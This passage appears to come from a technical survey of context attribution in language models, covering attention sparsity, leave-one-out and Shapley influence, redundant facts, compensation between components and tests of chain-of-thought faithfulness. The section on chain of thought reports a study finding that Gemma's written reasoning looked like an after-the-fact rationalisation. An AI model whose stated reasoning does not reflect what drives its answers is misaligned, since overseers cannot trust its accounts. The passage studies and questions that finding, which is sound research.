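tokens to retain all the useful ones. With K = 10 and p = 0.05, this is about 60 tokens for a context of 1,000. If p halves to 0.025 while the context grows to 4,000, the number still rises to about 110.

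With a 5 per cent tolerance on web text, renormalising the kept weights reduced the required size from 226 to 7 in Gemma-7B, from 33 to 15 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 14 to 8 in Mistral-7B. The two sets of runs may not have used exactly the same passages, but that can hardly explain the drop in Gemma. The next table shows the sizes that kept the loss on the fact questions within 0.1 nats of the full model's.

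| Model | Original weights, no background | Original weights, 4,000 tokens of background | Renormalised, no background | Renormalised, 4,000 tokens of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 760 | 32 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | no tested size up to 256 was enough | 8 | 16 |

Much of the growth under the original weights therefore came from losing attention weight rather than particular information. As with a single token, renormalising cancels whatever the dropped and kept values have in common. If all the values were identical, a head could keep one token and lose nothing with renormalisation, whereas without it the head would have to keep 95 per cent of the attention to stay within 5 per cent of its original output. Under uniform attention, that means keeping 95 per cent of the tokens.

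Renormalising doesn't always reduce the required size. When Mudarisov and colleagues ranked tokens by attention weight times value norm, renormalising raised Mistral's required size from 9 to 11 at a 10 per cent tolerance. It also doesn't always remove the effect of background. On the fact questions, Gemma's renormalised size still grew from 8 to 32 with a looser tolerance of 0.2 nats. The full models also answered less accurately with the background present, so a small set in that case may only preserve a poor answer.

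A single limit for the whole network can also hide large differences between heads. When Mudarisov and colleagues restricted only the first layer of Gemma-7B to 128 tokens per query, without renormalising, the loss rose by 71 per cent. Restricting one head in that layer raised it by 62 per cent, in a smaller sample of texts. In Mistral, restricting any one layer to 8 tokens raised the loss by at most 0.3 per cent. Gemma's figure of 226 may depend on very few heads, while most of the others could drop far more tokens.

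## When does leave-one-out influence mislead about what the model used?

Even when measured exactly, leave-one-out influence can be a poor guide to how much the model used a token, though people often use it to measure this. The most obvious case is when the model has a second source for the same information.

### When the prompt repeats a fact

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, that both give the standard dose of a drug as 8 mg, and a sentence C that tells the patient to take twice the standard dose. The model answers "16 mg", which requires C and at least one of A and B. Deleting only A or only B doesn't change the answer's log-probability, but deleting both, or deleting C, lowers it by 6 nats.

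Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over subsets of the prompt. Start with an empty prompt, add the sentences in a random order, and record how much each one raises the log-probability when it arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average gain over all orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

S runs over all subsets of the other n − 1 sentences, and f(S) is the log-probability with only S in the prompt. C completes the evidence in four of the six possible orders, while A and B each complete it in one.

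| Sentence | Leave-one-out drop | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A (dose) | 0 | 1 |
| B (dose again) | 0 | 1 |
| C (take twice the dose) | 6 | 4 |

Shapley values give the two copies some credit, but they don't predict the effect of removing both, which is 6 rather than 1 + 1. They also don't show that either copy is dispensable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two identical models, each of which gets positive credit although the other could replace it. Identical items share their credit equally, so with many copies even the Shapley values become small, as *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves for duplicate reasoning attempts.

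Shapley values also take far more computation than leave-one-out. An exact calculation has to evaluate every subset (*TokenShapley*, 2025), and 30 sentences have about a billion. Sampling random orders takes less computation, and Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the sampling error in *Shapley Context Pruning*. If f always lies between 0 and 1, their formula requires about 2,900 orders to get all the values for 10,000 tokens within 0.1 with 99 per cent probability. That is 29 million evaluations, compared with 10,000 for leave-one-out. Rough estimates can do worse than leave-one-out. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on four decision-tuned models, Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a small sample of subsets, ranked marked evidence first for 57 to 63 per cent of questions, compared with 75 to 80 per cent for exact leave-one-out.

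Chen and colleagues compared the two scores using the same small network, which they had trained to value sets of sentences. In a prompt that gave a new dose twice and named the issuing officer twice, those four sentences had leave-one-out scores between −0.1 and 0.1 but Shapley values between 0.5 and 0.8. On HotpotQA, the two scores were almost equally likely to rank a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one, with a probability of 0.784 for Shapley values and 0.779 for leave-one-out. Duplicates may therefore matter little on some standard datasets, although a small network trained on human labels is weak evidence about a language model.

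Long documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched reports, slides and papers for every place that states a fact needed to answer a question. For 19.5 per cent of test questions in one benchmark, the fact also appeared outside the annotated location, often in a sentence repeating a number from a chart. They then masked parts of six-page inputs and checked which correct answers stayed correct.

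| Model | Answers with a copy in the input | Survive masking the marked place | Survive masking every known copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

The samples are small, but the gap is large in all four models, at 41 to 56 points. Masking one region shows whether the answer depends on that region, and masking every copy of the fact shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues stress that neither test can identify which copy the model read.

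The most direct remedy is to remove all the copies together, which requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues' automatic search for copies closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking the marked place and masking every known copy. Another way to find them is to measure how pairs interact. With C always in the prompt, the interaction of A and B is

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) = 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6

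if we count log-probability from its level without the dose. A strongly negative value marks two interchangeable sources. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this by training a classifier on text with invented tokens, two of which were interchangeable. Their interaction was clearly negative in every test item. The corresponding patterns for a token that decides alone and for two tokens that work only together appeared in just 35 to 38 per cent and 3 to 6 per cent of items. The method therefore seems useful for finding copies but not for classifying evidence in general. Testing every pair in a 10,000-token prompt would take about 50 million runs, so it also needs a shortlist.

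### When the model already knows the fact

In Yuan and colleagues' test, between 20 and 53 per cent of the answers stayed the same when every known copy was masked. Some of these may be lucky guesses or come from copies that the search missed, but a model can also know a fact from its training. A passage that supports the answer then has a leave-one-out score near zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page stating that `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. A model that learned this in training gives the same answer without the page.

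To control what the models knew, they fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. They ranked the passages for each model before and after fine-tuning, using four attribution methods, including AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out.

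The two rankings agreed poorly. Their overlap, weighted towards the top ranks, was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random orders of six passages would overlap by about 0.33 on average, so some rankings were barely more stable than chance. New knowledge may not be the only reason, since passages with nearly equal effects can easily swap places. The scores based on the answer's log-probability are stronger evidence. They shifted downwards after fine-tuning, as we would expect if the models relied less on the passages.

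Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned, on the theory that a relevant passage with a low score must be familiar. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A low score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a passage is irrelevant or familiar.

They distinguish whether a passage's text affects the response from whether the knowledge in it does, and call the scores unfaithful because the scores measure only the text's effect. This criticism seems too harsh, since leave-one-out correctly predicts that the answer would be the same without the passage. The mistake is to conclude from a low score that the passage doesn't support the answer. One extra run without any context helps avoid this mistake. If the answer is just as probable in that run, the model didn't need the context, and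 low scores aren't evidence that any passage fails to support the answer. If the answer becomes much less probable although every passage scores near zero, redundancy among the passages is the likelier explanation.

### When other components compensate

Removing part of a network can change what the rest of it does. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B, other layers partly made up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the answer's logit, and a later component responds to the head's output by subtracting 1. Without the head, the logit loses 3 but regains 1, so it falls by only 2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures compensation as the difference between the head's direct effect (3 in this example) and the actual fall (2).

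Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a later component that seems to repair damage was already pushing the other way in the intact model. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually varied the signal from these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units, mostly single neurons. In 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these 68 opposed it. If a backup switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. The linear responses are good evidence that the opposition was already present in the intact model on this task, but the study tested only a one-word verdict.

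*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed retrieval heads, which fetch information from the context, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so at least part of that response must come through other routes.

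These experiments removed components rather than tokens. Deleting a token that retrieval heads read also removes what those heads would have contributed, so other components are likely to respond similarly. Total influence includes these responses, so it correctly measures the effect on the outcome but can understate how much the token contributed before other components offset the loss. Local influence can overstate the token's effect on the answer, because a large change in one head's output may barely change the answer.

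### When the model reacts to the damage

Deleting a word can leave a sentence that hardly anyone would write, and part of the measured change may come from the broken sentence rather than the lost content. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on damaged questions and passages, leaving the answer intact. Deleting words or replacing them with function words such as "the" did the most harm. Shuffling the letters inside words did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. This order doesn't isolate the effect of unnatural text, because deletion and replacement also remove the most information.

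Their experiment with small transformers trained on number sequences is more informative. At first, the models were still right half the time with 40 per cent of positions corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, that figure rose to 90 per cent, and accuracy on clean sequences did not measurably fall. Retraining also made Hase and colleagues' BERT classifiers less sensitive to damaged inputs, so a leave-one-out score depends partly on how much the model has been trained on inputs with gaps.

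Cutting or masking a token can leave the text ungrammatical. Replacing it can keep the text fluent, but the influence score then also depends on the substitute.

Zeroing can push the network's internal values far outside their normal range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 6 for the matching false one, so a neutral value would be 5. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where the normal activation for the true statement is at +1 and for the false one at −1, an activation of 0 is at +5. Setting the neuron to 0 therefore exaggerates the signal for "true" fivefold instead of removing it.

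To help separate lost content from general damage, we can also delete a comparable but irrelevant token as a control and subtract its effect. The answer's wording is usually too coarse a measure for this comparison. In *SELD* (2026), neither deleting a key sentence nor deleting a control sentence changed the answer in 63 to 78 per cent of pairs. When the answer didn't change, even the fall in its likelihood was a weak signal of lost evidence, scoring 28.8 points below the paper's own detection method.

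### Pieces of words, sentences and reasoning steps

The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of operation. If a tokenizer splits "Copenhagen" into "Copen" and "hagen", either piece may be enough to identify the city. Both then get low scores even if the answer depends entirely on the word. This fits Garg and Beck's finding that shuffled letters do less harm than missing words, since models can often recover a word from what is left of it. Liaw and colleagues note that their method works for any division of the prompt into groups of tokens, so we can score whole words instead.

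Deleting larger units is not always more reliable, because a token can have more influence than the sentence that contains it. Suppose the prompt includes the sentence "The dose is not 5 mg" and asks whether the dose is 5 mg. Deleting "not" reverses the answer. Deleting the whole sentence removes the evidence, but the model may still answer "no" by default.

The same question applies to a chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes before its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether these steps drive the answer. They put an error such as "15 × 2 = 32" into one step, cut off all later steps, and measured how much of the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer disappeared. The table gives the average reduction in this lead on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and GSM8K, a set of school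 arithmetic problems.

| Model | Accuracy on PrOntoQA | Loss of lead, PrOntoQA | Loss of lead, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | −52.5% | 61.5% |

In arithmetic, the answer clearly depended on the written steps. On the logic puzzles, Gemma's lead grew by half when its reasoning was wrong and incomplete. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma already had its answer and that the chain was a rationalisation. But a chain that changes the lead by half does influence the model, in this case against the correct answer. Although the result is good evidence that Gemma didn't need the chain, it is poor evidence that Gemma ignored it.

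Ye and colleagues also report that influence peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through a chain and then fades, so the remaining steps could be dropped. Their results for individual tasks are less regular. In arithmetic the peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8, but for Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles it came at the last step, which leaves nothing to drop. They acknowledge that the design also mixes two effects, since a small loss at step 5 may mean either that the model relied little on step 5 or that steps 1 to 4 were already enough. The second case is redundancy again, which is likely to be common in reasoning because later steps often repeat earlier results. Correcting for it would require changing a step while keeping the later ones, and then also changing every later step that repeats its result.

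### What a small upper bound shows

Suppose we could prove that masking a certain token changes no logit by more than 0.5, and the model's top-ranked next word has a logit 2 higher than the runner-up's. The bound is less than half the lead, so by Stambler and colleagues' argument, the same word still ranks first after masking. For a longer answer, the bound must be less than half the lead at each step. The conclusion covers only masking that token in this prompt, with every other token in place.

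It doesn't follow that the model ignored the token's content. In the dose example, the influence of sentence A is exactly zero, so even a perfect bound would be zero, yet the model may have taken the dose from A. Small bounds for A and B separately don't limit their joint effect either. To limit that, we need a bound for deleting A from the full prompt and another for deleting B from the prompt without A:

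|f(full) − f(without A and B)| ≤ |f(full) − f(without A)| + |f(without A) − f(without A and B)|

In the example, the two terms on the right are 0 and 6. The second is large because B becomes essential once A is missing.

A bound that holds for every prompt of about the same length would also limit the effect of deleting more than one token. If no single deletion in any such prompt could change f by more than ε, deleting A and then B could change it by at most 2ε. With a small ε, deleting both copies, or all the pieces of a split word, would therefore have little effect. The theorems on long contexts give bounds of this kind, but for trained models at current lengths ε is far too large to be useful. Bounds that use the measured attention weights of one prompt are much tighter, but they don't limit the effect of deleting both copies, because the weights can change once the first copy is deleted.

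A better test of whether the model uses a particular copy is to edit it. If we change the dose in A to 9 mg and leave B at 8 mg, a shift in the answer towards 18 mg shows that the model uses A, at least in the edited prompt. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still have used A in the original prompt, because the edit makes the two copies contradict each other and the model may then follow B.
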